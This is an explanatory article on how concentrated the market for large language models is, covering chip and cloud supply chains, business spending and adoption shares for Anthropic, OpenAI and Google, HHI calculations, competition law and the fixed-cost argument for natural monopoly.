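# Market Concentration in Software and Corporate Control of Access to Large Language Models

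## What does it mean for a few companies to control access to language models?

A large language model, or language model for short, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate and analyse text, including computer code. Hospitals use language models to summarise patient records, law firms use them to check contracts, and programmers use them to write software. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. Training one costs so much that only a handful of companies do it, and at the end of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead. Most of each company's customers send text to computers that the company owns or rents and pay for the text they get back, without ever having a copy of the model. The company decides who may use the model, at what price, under what rules and for how long.

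Besides the model's developer, a company that rents out the computers can influence access by favouring one model over another, and so can a company whose software the doctor already uses. Officials worried about this early on. *The AI Supply Chain* (Iyer, 2023) reported a speech by Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, one of the country's two competition agencies. Bedoya was concerned that the big technology companies owned or controlled most of what the AI business needs, from the chips to the screen where people type.

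### One request, from the clinic to the chip and back

Suppose a doctor preparing for an appointment uses an application to summarise the past two years of a patient's record. The application collects the notes and test results, adds a written instruction and sends the text through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software sends requests to a model and receives answers. The request goes to a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud company, a firm that rents out computing power at very large scale. Software there checks the account and splits the text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The model, a very large set of numbers stored in the memory of specialised chips, produces the summary one token at a time. The application then shows the summary to the doctor, and the model provider, the company that develops the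 model and sells access to it, usually bills by the token.

Economists sort the firms involved into layers. *AI, competition, and regulation* (2025), a briefing paper from the economics consultancy Oxera, describes three: inputs (computing power, data and expertise), modelling, and deployment. Corrigan's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025) separates infrastructure, models and applications. It adds distribution (the app stores, devices and software packages through which a product reaches its users) as another point where a firm can obstruct others.

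Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of AI chips, though estimates of its share depend on what they count. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates of around 80% of high-end data-centre chips, while Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) attributes over 66% of computing capacity in late 2025 to Nvidia, but only about half of the chips by number. Part of the gap probably comes from Google, which designs its own chips and runs them mainly in its own data centres, so they add to the world's capacity without competing for many of Nvidia's customers. Nvidia and most of its rivals do not manufacture their own chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of them. Huawei, cut off from TSMC by US export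 controls, has its chips built through a separate supply chain and had roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives them 26%, 19% and 16% of the $168 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined share was 61%, compared with 63% a year before and 61% in 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The market grew to about two and a half times its size over those three years while their combined share hardly changed, though Amazon lost share to Google. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than cloud spending as a whole. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google held the most. Epoch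 AI also notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

In a hospital, a request can pass through several companies' software before it reaches a language model. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States, also builds its own AI tools. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with one that draws on patient records during office visits, according to *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026). Abridge, an independent application developer, offers an assistant that works inside record systems at more than 300 health systems, according to *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026). OpenAI now serves hospitals directly with ChatGPT for Healthcare. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) collects five health-system leaders'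 reactions to a link between that product and Epic's software. All three products need the patient's record, so the supplier of the record software has some influence over each of them, whoever trained the underlying model.

Some firms work in one layer, while others work in all of them. Economists call owning several successive stages of supply vertical integration. According to Corrigan, Google has its own cloud, models, applications and app store, so it pays few other firms and faces little threat from them. Anthropic trains models and sells applications, but in 2025 it relied largely on other firms' computers and sales channels. The distinction has since become less clear. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the model provider xAI, appeared for the first time among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure services, with shares of 2% and 3% respectively.

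### Forms of access, and what the customer is left with

The most familiar form of access is a chat product such as ChatGPT, a website or app for which the model provider supplies both the application and the model. With an API, the customer is usually an application developer, who designs the product and pays the provider for each request. Customers can also buy access through a cloud company that sells its own and other firms' models under its existing contracts, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google does with Vertex AI. This may well be the easiest way to buy for a hospital whose lawyers have already approved one cloud company's handling of patient data. It also places the cloud company between the provider and the customer.

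Providers can also release a model only to selected customers. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020, at first admitting developers from a waiting list. Developers who are admitted can start building while their competitors are still unable to buy access.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), others can download and run, even if its developer never published the training data. The hospital could run such a model on its own machines, so patient records would not have to leave the building, but it would need the chips and the staff to do so. Corrigan points out that a small developer can also fine-tune a finished open model (train it further on a smaller, specialised set of data), which skips the most expensive stage of the work. Licences may still restrict what users do with the weights.

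Customers can use a closed model only as a service. They cannot inspect its parameters, training data or workings, which is why people call it a black box. If Tuesday's summaries are worse than Monday's, the hospital can compare the texts, but it cannot open the model to find out whether the provider altered it, changed the instructions the provider adds to each request, or did nothing. The hospital keeps its documents, its instructions and the answers it has received, but not the model. When the provider retires a version, the hospital can no longer run it, and even a version fine-tuned on the hospital's own data normally stays on the provider's servers. By contrast, somebody who downloaded an open-weight model in 2025 can run the same file in 2035, if the hardware still works.

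### Sellers, buyers and market power

A monopoly is a market with a single seller. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. An oligopoly is a market with few sellers, such as Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the fast memory used in AI chips.

The same can happen on the buying side. In a monopsony there is one buyer, as when a mine is the only employer in a remote town and can pay miners less than they would earn if a second mine opened. In an oligopsony there are few buyers, such as supermarket chains buying from thousands of farmers. Such buyers can push down prices or dictate terms, and large software companies that choose a model on behalf of millions of users may be in that position. A big buyer could also harm its rivals by requiring suppliers to serve nobody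 else. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* considers whether an AI company could do this to suppliers of computing power. Using figures from 2023, it finds no significant risk at the time of writing, when most AI companies either lacked the buying power or belonged to groups with their own computers.

A large market share gives a company market power when customers cannot easily leave and newcomers cannot easily start. Market power is the ability to hold prices above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing so much business that doing so becomes unprofitable. A bakery that sells 80% of the bread in a town has little of it if anyone with an oven can open next door within a month, because a price rise will bring in competitors. Nvidia's position is more worrying because its customers are harder to win away. Koh explains that a firm which builds its products on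 CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming toolkit, ties its entire code to Nvidia's hardware, so moving to another maker's chips is a hassle even if they are cheaper or faster. The money, time and quality that a customer loses in such a move are called the switching cost. A firm with a modest market share can have more power over its existing customers, if their switching costs are high, than a firm with a large share whose customers can switch freely.

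### How software became concentrated before

Most companies do not last. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* (Stucke and Ezrachi) cites one study in which half of all newly listed US companies had left the stock market within about ten and a half years, and another of 209 platforms that failed over two decades, most of which lasted about five years or less. Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have lasted, for reasons that long predate language models.

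An operating system is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, so the seller with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer, an advantage called an economy of scale. Microsoft Windows also benefited from a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Developers wrote programs for the system with the most users, and those programs attracted more users. Office software had a similar network effect because colleagues wanted to open each other's files. Microsoft also bundled its word processor, spreadsheet and presentation program, selling them as one package, so a rival with a better spreadsheet had to win over customers who had already paid for Microsoft's.

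In search, the advantage came from data. Google learned from every query and click which results people wanted, better results brought more queries, and a newcomer began with neither. Stucke and Ezrachi observe that Google still dominated search in 2024, after Microsoft had spent billions on Bing. Cloud computing favours firms that are already rich because it requires enormous data centres, and customers who have built their systems on one cloud find it expensive to move to another. Takeovers also helped the large firms. Stucke and Ezrachi list "acquire-copy-or-kill" among the methods those firms used to deal with promising rivals.

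These are the companies that now fund, host or sell language models. In January 2023 Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, agreed to invest $10 billion in it in cash and cloud credits. Corrigan takes the deal as a sign that OpenAI's triumph with ChatGPT was "short-lived", since the start-up then needed a giant to pay for its computers. That looks too gloomy at the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed in 2014, are still at the frontier, and Google is the only old software giant there with them. The older firms have more control over the layers around the model.

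### What competition law forbids

Competition cases in the United States and the European Union depend on three questions. The European provisions in the first two rows come from the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Did rivals agree not to compete? | Sherman Act, section 1, on agreements in restraint of trade | Article 101, on agreements that restrict competition |
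| Did a dominant firm exclude others? | Sherman Act, section 2, on monopolisation | Article 102, on abuse of a dominant position |
| Would a merger reduce competition? | Clayton Act, section 7, on acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition | EU Merger Regulation, on mergers that would significantly impede effective competition |

Neither system forbids a company from winning most of a market with a better model. In the United States, the company may then charge what it likes. In the EU, Article 102 covers unfair prices, though the European Commission seldom brings such cases. The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties in advance for gatekeepers, companies that the Commission has designated as controlling an important route between businesses and users.

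The second question causes most of the difficulty. Lawyers call it foreclosure when a firm shuts rivals out of an input they need or a route to customers. For language models, the input might be computing power and the route might be a phone or an office software package. But a firm is generally free to choose whom it deals with, and US courts make few exceptions. The best-known exception comes from a case Slawson describes, in which a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen withdrew from a joint pass with the fourth and then refused even to sell lift tickets to its rival. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because the jury could conclude that it had given up short-term gains to weaken a competitor.

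Later courts read that case narrowly. In a suit against Facebook, the court required an earlier course of voluntary dealing with the rival, a product that the firm still sells to others, and a sacrifice of profit that makes sense only as a way to harm competition. Slawson applies this test to a hypothetical in which Microsoft dominates cloud computing. If Microsoft cut off every AI customer except OpenAI while it had computers standing idle, it would probably lose in court. If it took the capacity from those customers for its own models, and the models became much better, it would win. The more likely dispute is one in which Microsoft takes the capacity and its models improve only slightly. Under the Facebook test, a conceivable business reason may be enough to defeat the rival's claim, even though the rival would still be without computers.

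## How concentrated is the market for language models?

American businesses spend most of their language-model budgets with Anthropic and OpenAI. Almost the same number of firms pay for each. On a marketplace popular with app developers, Google and xAI have each led at times. These estimates differ because they measure different things among different customers. Some also come from people who work for investors in the companies being ranked.

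### Who gets the money

Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, regularly estimates what businesses pay for models through APIs. In its annual report on generative AI in large companies (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of this spending at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller providers shared the other 12%.

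These shares are estimates, since most of the companies published no detailed accounts. Tully and colleagues surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies already using AI and asked how much of their AI work ran on each model. They weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and compared the result with public financial figures where they could. The measure excludes employees' chat subscriptions, AI features built into other software, and all customers outside the United States.

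The next edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), appeared in November 2026 and drew on a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers. Anthropic's share had grown to 55% and OpenAI's to 31%, while Google's had dropped to 9%, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese business press account of the report.

A rival survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), reported in January that OpenAI received about 56% of the model spending of 100 very large companies. It was published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Each investor's survey thus puts the investor's own company first, which raises the possibility of bias, though differences between the samples probably explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues surveyed only firms with at least $500 million in revenue and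 left out AI coding start-ups, and coding is where Anthropic is strongest. Revenue provides a partial check on the surveys. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in 2026 and had reached an annual rate of $44 billion by mid-May, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI's revenue includes many consumer subscriptions, so Anthropic's lead among businesses was presumably larger.

### How many firms pay

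Ramp, which supplies American businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software, bases its AI Index on actual transactions. The index covers more than 85,000 firms and counts a firm as a model provider's customer if it paid that provider anything during the month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the firms paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI.

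A firm with one subscription counts as much in these figures as a firm that spends millions. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, calculates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the two leaders' revenue. Ramp also tracks token spending for a smaller group of firms that use its cost-management tool, and the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much wider there. Anthropic received 60.5% of this spending in the week to 23 October, and OpenAI received 35.1%. Four weeks earlier the split was 51.3% to 44.2%, so a single week's figure deserves little weight. Ramp also warns that this group does not represent all the AI spending it sees.

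Anthropic first passed OpenAI in business adoption in April 2026, by 34.4% of firms to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Ramp then revised its method to capture more spending by larger businesses, which raised both companies' figures. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) puts Anthropic at 41% in May, up 2.5 points from April, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. The revised April figures would therefore be 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, with OpenAI still ahead. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, also dates the change of lead to May.

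Ramp concedes that its customers may be more likely than other firms to adopt AI, and Сизов points out that the sample leans towards technology companies and misses large enterprises that manage their spending through suppliers such as American Express. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that payment records also miss free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily each firm uses what it buys.

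These gaps probably lower Google's measured share the most. Only 4.5% of Ramp's firms paid for Google's AI in the spring of 2026, but many others had Gemini models included in their Workspace office package, as Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) acknowledges. Google does far better in data on use. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports on 162 enterprises that named their main platform for building agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. OpenAI's was the main platform for 33% of them, Google's for 24% and Anthropic's for 11%.

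None of these sources measures consumer use. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home for free appears in neither Menlo's estimates nor Ramp's, so the business figures are a poor guide to which assistants the public uses.

### Customers of both companies

Many firms appear in both Anthropic's total and OpenAI's. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that in January 2026, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and 16% of all firms paid both, up from 8% a year earlier. By May, Ramp found that 52% of the firms using either company used both. Applied to April's original figures, that is about 23% of all firms and two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. So more firms were buying from both, but a growing share of Anthropic's customers did not pay OpenAI.

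It is less clear whether customers are adding a second provider or leaving the first. In January, Ramp ruled out large-scale switching because both companies were losing only about 4% of their business customers a month. In May, it reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless some of the firms that "switched" had moved most of their work but kept paying the old supplier.

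### Tokens on two marketplaces

Counting tokens measures how much work models do regardless of price, so cheap models have a larger share by tokens than by revenue. In Menlo's 2026 figures, as 岳 reports them, open-weight models processed 19% of US businesses' tokens but earned 4% of the money, because their tokens cost less than a fifth as much as other models' tokens.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) draws on usage records from two marketplaces. The first, OpenRouter, gives developers a single connection to hundreds of models from competing companies. The researchers analysed its published statistics, including each model's daily token count, for January to December 2025. OpenRouter offers nearly every model available through an API, but its data include few details about individual customers. Its users are disproportionately young software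 businesses, and programming accounts for nearly half of their recent tokens. The second source, Microsoft's Azure cloud, offers a limited choice of models but supplied records of what individual firms used each day between July 2023 and June 2025. Azure's customers probably include more established companies. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third at both Amazon and Boston University. The researchers caution against treating the market shares they calculated as those of the whole market.

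The lead on OpenRouter changed repeatedly. Anthropic peaked at 50% of tokens early in 2025, Google passed 40% around the middle of the year, and xAI took business from both after releasing a cheap programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August. The ranking of individual models changed even faster. The ten most popular models in December processed about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had been available in February.

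Much of this turnover consists of companies replacing their own products. Demirer and colleagues compared usage in the 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released earlier that month, seemed to bring in new usage without taking much from rivals. These comparisons have no control group, so other events in the same weeks could distort them. Still, the Claude result suggests that many of Anthropic's customers were choosing between versions of Claude rather than reconsidering the company with each release.

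The Azure records are limited evidence of multi-homing, the use of several competing providers at the same time. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure between mid-2023 and mid-2025, so a firm using several models was usually trying several products from one company. Over that period, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to almost 50%. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, a pattern that Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. The surveys are more informative about whether firms stay loyal to one company. Of the large firms that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 81% were using or testing models from three or more families, though that figure does not measure how they divided their work among them.

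### Putting a number on concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a thousand equal firms score 10. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so leaving out the many tiny providers that every survey misses barely changes the index.

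With Menlo's shares for the end of 2025, the three leaders contribute 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770 to the HHI. Tully and colleagues do not break down the remaining 12% in their text, but Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put Meta at 9% a few months earlier. If Meta had fallen to 8%, it would add 64, bringing the total to 2,834. The last 4% could add at most 16, if one firm held all of it, so the HHI would be no higher than 2,850. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about three and a half.

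The same sum for September 2026 gives 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067, and at most 4,092 with the remaining 5%, which is equivalent to about two and a half firms of equal size. Ramp's token-spending shares for late October give about 4,900, close to the 5,000 that two firms with half the market each would give. The Andreessen Horowitz survey has a different leader from Menlo's but also implies a high figure, since OpenAI's 56% alone contributes 3,136. Ramp's percentages of paying firms cannot be used in the formula because they count some customers twice and do not add up to 100.

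The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission use the HHI to screen mergers. Their 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, and in February 2025 the commission's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that those guidelines would stay in effect. In such a market, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100, though the companies can rebut the presumption. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*. On Menlo's 2026 figures, OpenAI has 31% of the market, so buying a rival with 2% would raise the HHI by 2 × 31 × 2 = 124, which exceeds the 100-point threshold.

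*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) calculates that concentration, measured by HHI, fell 54%, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% and that of the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose from zero to 13%. These figures are hard to interpret because none of the sources described in the paper's data section records how much customers bought, which is needed to calculate market shares. The sources are a database of models' characteristics and training costs, a snapshot of prices on OpenRouter, and 62 price records compiled by hand. DeepSeek's 13% might be plausible as a share of tokens worldwide, but only 0.3% of Ramp's firms paid DeepSeek in September 2026.

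Du labels the latest figure, 2,086, "moderately concentrated", using cut-offs of 1,500 and 2,500 from the agencies' 2010 guidelines. Under the 2023 guidelines, every value in the series indicates a highly concentrated market.

### Contestable market or oligopoly?

Economists call a market contestable when newcomers can enter and leave so cheaply that even a single seller has to keep its prices down. Ramp comes close to describing the model business this way in its commentary on Anthropic's rise, as an industry where "newcomers can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months". A good deal of evidence supports this view. OpenAI lost half of its share in under two years. SpaceX's AI business increased its share of Ramp's firms by 2.2 percentage points in October 2026 alone, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. The shift was even larger among open-weight models. Chinese developers accounted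 for roughly a tenth of US enterprises' use of these models at the end of 2025, and for 89% of the spending on them by the following September.

Menlo's estimates over a longer period make the other case.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Three together | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 69% | 2,693 |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% | 2,049 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% | 2,770 |
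| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 95% | 4,067 |

The leader changed, but the new leader was already in the group, and the group's combined share rose every time. Concentration fell while Anthropic and Google were catching up with OpenAI, then rose above its old level as Anthropic pulled ahead. Demirer and colleagues found a similar divide on OpenRouter. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed models from 75 open-weight developers, most of them recent arrivals, while the number of closed-model developers had stayed at ten since April. SpaceX gained new customers but received only about 2% of the token spending that Ramp tracked in late October.

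The market for language models among US businesses is therefore better described as an oligopoly. Its members are real rivals, because one can overtake the leader within a year or two and many customers already have accounts with both of the largest sellers. Sources disagree about how easily customers could move their work. Ramp considers the cost of switching minimal, whereas Wang and colleagues report that it is rising, and that large companies often keep older OpenAI models because they "work well enough".

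### Where the market ends

All of these shares depend on how the market is defined. The two sides in a monopolisation case usually dispute that definition first, because a firm with 55% of a narrow market may have 10% of a wide one. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's case against Meta after deciding that TikTok and YouTube competed in the same market as Facebook and Instagram.

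The standard way to define a market is the hypothetical monopolist test. Here, the test is whether a single company that sold every closed frontier model would profit from a small, lasting price rise, usually 5%. If the company charges $1.00 for a batch of tokens that costs 40 cents to process, it earns 60 cents. At $1.05 it earns 65 cents, and comes out ahead if it keeps more than 60/65 of its sales, or about 92%. If less than about 8% of sales would go elsewhere, closed frontier models are a market of their own. If more would go, say to open-weight models, the market has to include those too, and the test is repeated with the larger group. The result can mislead when prices are already well above the competitive level, because a monopolist tends to raise its price until customers are about to leave.

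None of the surveys asked customers what they would do after a 5% price rise, and the indirect evidence on whether they would switch to open models is mixed. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 96.4% of the businesses using platforms that host open-weight and other models in June 2026 also paid Anthropic or OpenAI. This suggests that businesses use open models in addition to closed ones. But a firm can keep paying Anthropic while moving some of its work to open models, and the open models' share of tokens in Menlo's surveys grew from 11% to 19% in a year.

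The market may also divide by use. Programmers need a model close to the frontier, while translators on OpenRouter mostly choose cheaper and weaker ones, so a price rise on the best coding models might drive few programmers away. Demirer and colleagues calculated HHIs of between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing on OpenRouter, and almost 8,000 for translation, roughly what two firms with 88% and 12% would produce. Concentration across all uses was considerably lower, because different companies lead in different fields. They do not claim that each use is legally a separate market. Spending on coding tools also looks concentrated. Businesses spent $34 billion on them in 2026, according to Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. Two companies took 70% of that spending, and one of them took more than half of the total. Those shares alone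 imply an HHI of at least 2,900.

Microsoft hardly appears in the rankings above, which cover models rather than applications. But Wang and colleagues found that its Copilot products led among large enterprises in both office chat and coding at the start of 2026. They count a hospital that pays for Copilot as Microsoft's customer, even if the model that writes the answers is OpenAI's.

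## Why might a few developers end up supplying most models?

Training a language model costs the same whether ten customers use it or ten million. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded from this that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $100 million or more to train, was the clear leader. Three years later, no firm has a monopoly, but three companies receive nearly all the money US businesses spend on models.

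### The cost argument

Vipra and Korinek make the argument in words, but it can also be expressed in algebra. If training a model costs F and serving each additional batch of requests costs c, then the total cost of selling q batches is F + cq, and the average cost per batch is F/q + c. As q grows, F/q shrinks and the average cost falls towards c.

Suppose training costs $10 billion and serving costs $2 per batch of a million tokens. A large firm sells 10 billion batches before its model goes out of date, and a small firm sells 2 billion.

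| Firm | Batches sold | Training cost per batch | Serving cost per batch | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 billion | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Small | 2 billion | $5.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| Large, with ten times the sales | 100 billion | $0.10 | $2.00 | $2.10 |
| Small, with ten times the sales | 20 billion | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |

At a price of $4 a batch, the large firm makes $10 billion and the small firm loses $6 billion. The small firm would lose money at that price even if serving cost nothing, because training alone costs it $5 a batch.

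One firm supplying all 12 billion batches would spend $34 billion. The two firms together spend $44 billion, and the extra $10 billion pays for a second model that does the same job as the first. This market is a natural monopoly at any size, because a second training run always costs something. But the extra cost matters less as the market grows. With ten times the sales, the small firm's average cost is 19% above the large firm's instead of 133%, and plenty of customers would pay 19% more for a model they preferred.

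If the two models differ enough, customers may value the choice at more than the cost of training the second. The market may also stop being a natural monopoly if the cost of serving another batch (c) rises with the amount served (q). A large supplier that has already used up the cheap chips and electricity might pay $5 to serve its next batch when a smaller rival could do it for $2. Even where one supplier would be cheapest, customers may be better off with two. Vipra and Korinek point out that a single producer would avoid duplicated training but gain substantial market power, which would let it keep the savings rather than pass them on to customers.

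A water company's pipes last for decades, but a frontier model is out of date within a year or so. The leading developer then has to pay the fixed cost F again to develop a new model, as its competitors do.

The same algebra gives a rough limit on the number of firms. If N equal firms share total sales of Q batches at price p, each earns (p − c)Q/N above its serving costs and needs at least F to survive, so N can be no larger than (p − c)Q/F. If customers pay $60 billion more than the cost of serving them and F is $10 billion, there is room for six developers. If F then triples to $30 billion while the $60 billion doubles to $120 billion, there is room for four. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revised version of the earlier paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought it unclear whether training costs or the size of the market would grow faster.

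### Training runs and data centres in 2026

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and research by Epoch AI that found such costs were growing two- to threefold each year. At that pace, an equivalent run in 2026 would cost between $1 billion and $3.5 billion, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an article on the prospectus for its stock-market listing. If that sum covers both training and serving models, all of Anthropic's training runs together cost less than about $22 billion a year at that rate.

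Data centres cost far more. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make over $720 billion in capital investments in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the forecasts the four companies gave investors in January and October.

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
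|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to invest up to $88 billion, though some of that presumably pays for rockets and satellites. The spending strains even companies of this size. In the third quarter, Microsoft was the only one of the five whose operations brought in more cash than it invested.

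A newcomer does not need anything like these sums, because the money also pays for Amazon's warehouses, Meta's advertising systems and machines that the cloud companies rent to others. Nor does spending guarantee customers. Meta will invest more than $130 billion this year, yet it receives very little of what US businesses spend on models. (Meta gave its models away for years, so its share of spending understates their use.)

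Anthropic has reached the top of the market with hardly any data centres of its own. Its capital investment in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, which Tully found surprisingly small. It rents computing capacity under contracts worth $630 billion, and must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the machines. Other accounts of the same S-1 filing give different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower figure, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

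Contracts like these change the cost argument because they turn much of c into F. Once a developer has to pay for the machines anyway, serving another customer costs very little until the machines are full. A developer with idle machines therefore has good reason to cut its prices, which makes it harder for smaller rivals to compete. But if demand falls short, the developer still has to pay for the machines.

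### Data, staff and users

Vipra and Korinek expected private data to favour the large technology companies, which hold people's emails, searches, photos and videos. Public text was running short, and its owners were restricting access to it. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI used to collect web pages. Developers can partly make up for missing text by training on text that models generate, but they then need more computing power. However, the companies with the most private data have not won the business market. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic started out with a search engine, an email service or a social network.

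Skilled staff are scarce because it takes years to learn how to build frontier models. The best researchers also want to work where they have the most computing power, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to leave a leading company. Universities struggle to train more researchers when industry hires most of their graduates. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite. But people can also leave a leading company to start a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, later founded xAI. The shortage therefore probably does more to limit how many frontier developers can exist at once than to protect any one of them.

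The developer of a popular model also collects more conversations and corrections from users, which it can use to train the next version. This resembles the advantage that made Google hard to catch in search, but it seems weaker here. Korinek and Vipra do not consider such data the main source of better models, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can gain more from it than the leader if each extra piece of data improves the model less than the last. ChatGPT also doesn't become much more useful to one person when another signs up. Korinek and Vipra give more weight to habit, which makes it much harder for a competitor to attract users away from a dominant service.

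### Secrets, patents and complementary assets

In the 1980s the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. He argued that profit depends on whether rivals can copy the idea and on who owns the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to turn the idea into a product people buy. Brands and distribution, for example, have kept Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk dominant in insulin more than twenty years after their patents on the formulas expired. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) apply Teece's framework to AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They argue that secrecy and patents are unlikely to keep innovative rivals out for long, but that control of complementary assets will probably produce a highly concentrated market.

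Patents are probably not the reason a few developers might supply most models. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in a paper anyone could read. Much of the later work may be too abstract to patent, and the patent office works more slowly than the industry changes.

Azoulay and colleagues are less consistent about secrecy. In one part of the paper, they tentatively conclude that the pioneers have tight control over their knowledge. Developers can keep a model's weights and training data secret, and much of the skill is a feel for what works, which engineers acquire by trial and error. This conclusion is compatible with what they say elsewhere if secrets protect a leader only until its employees leave and take them along.

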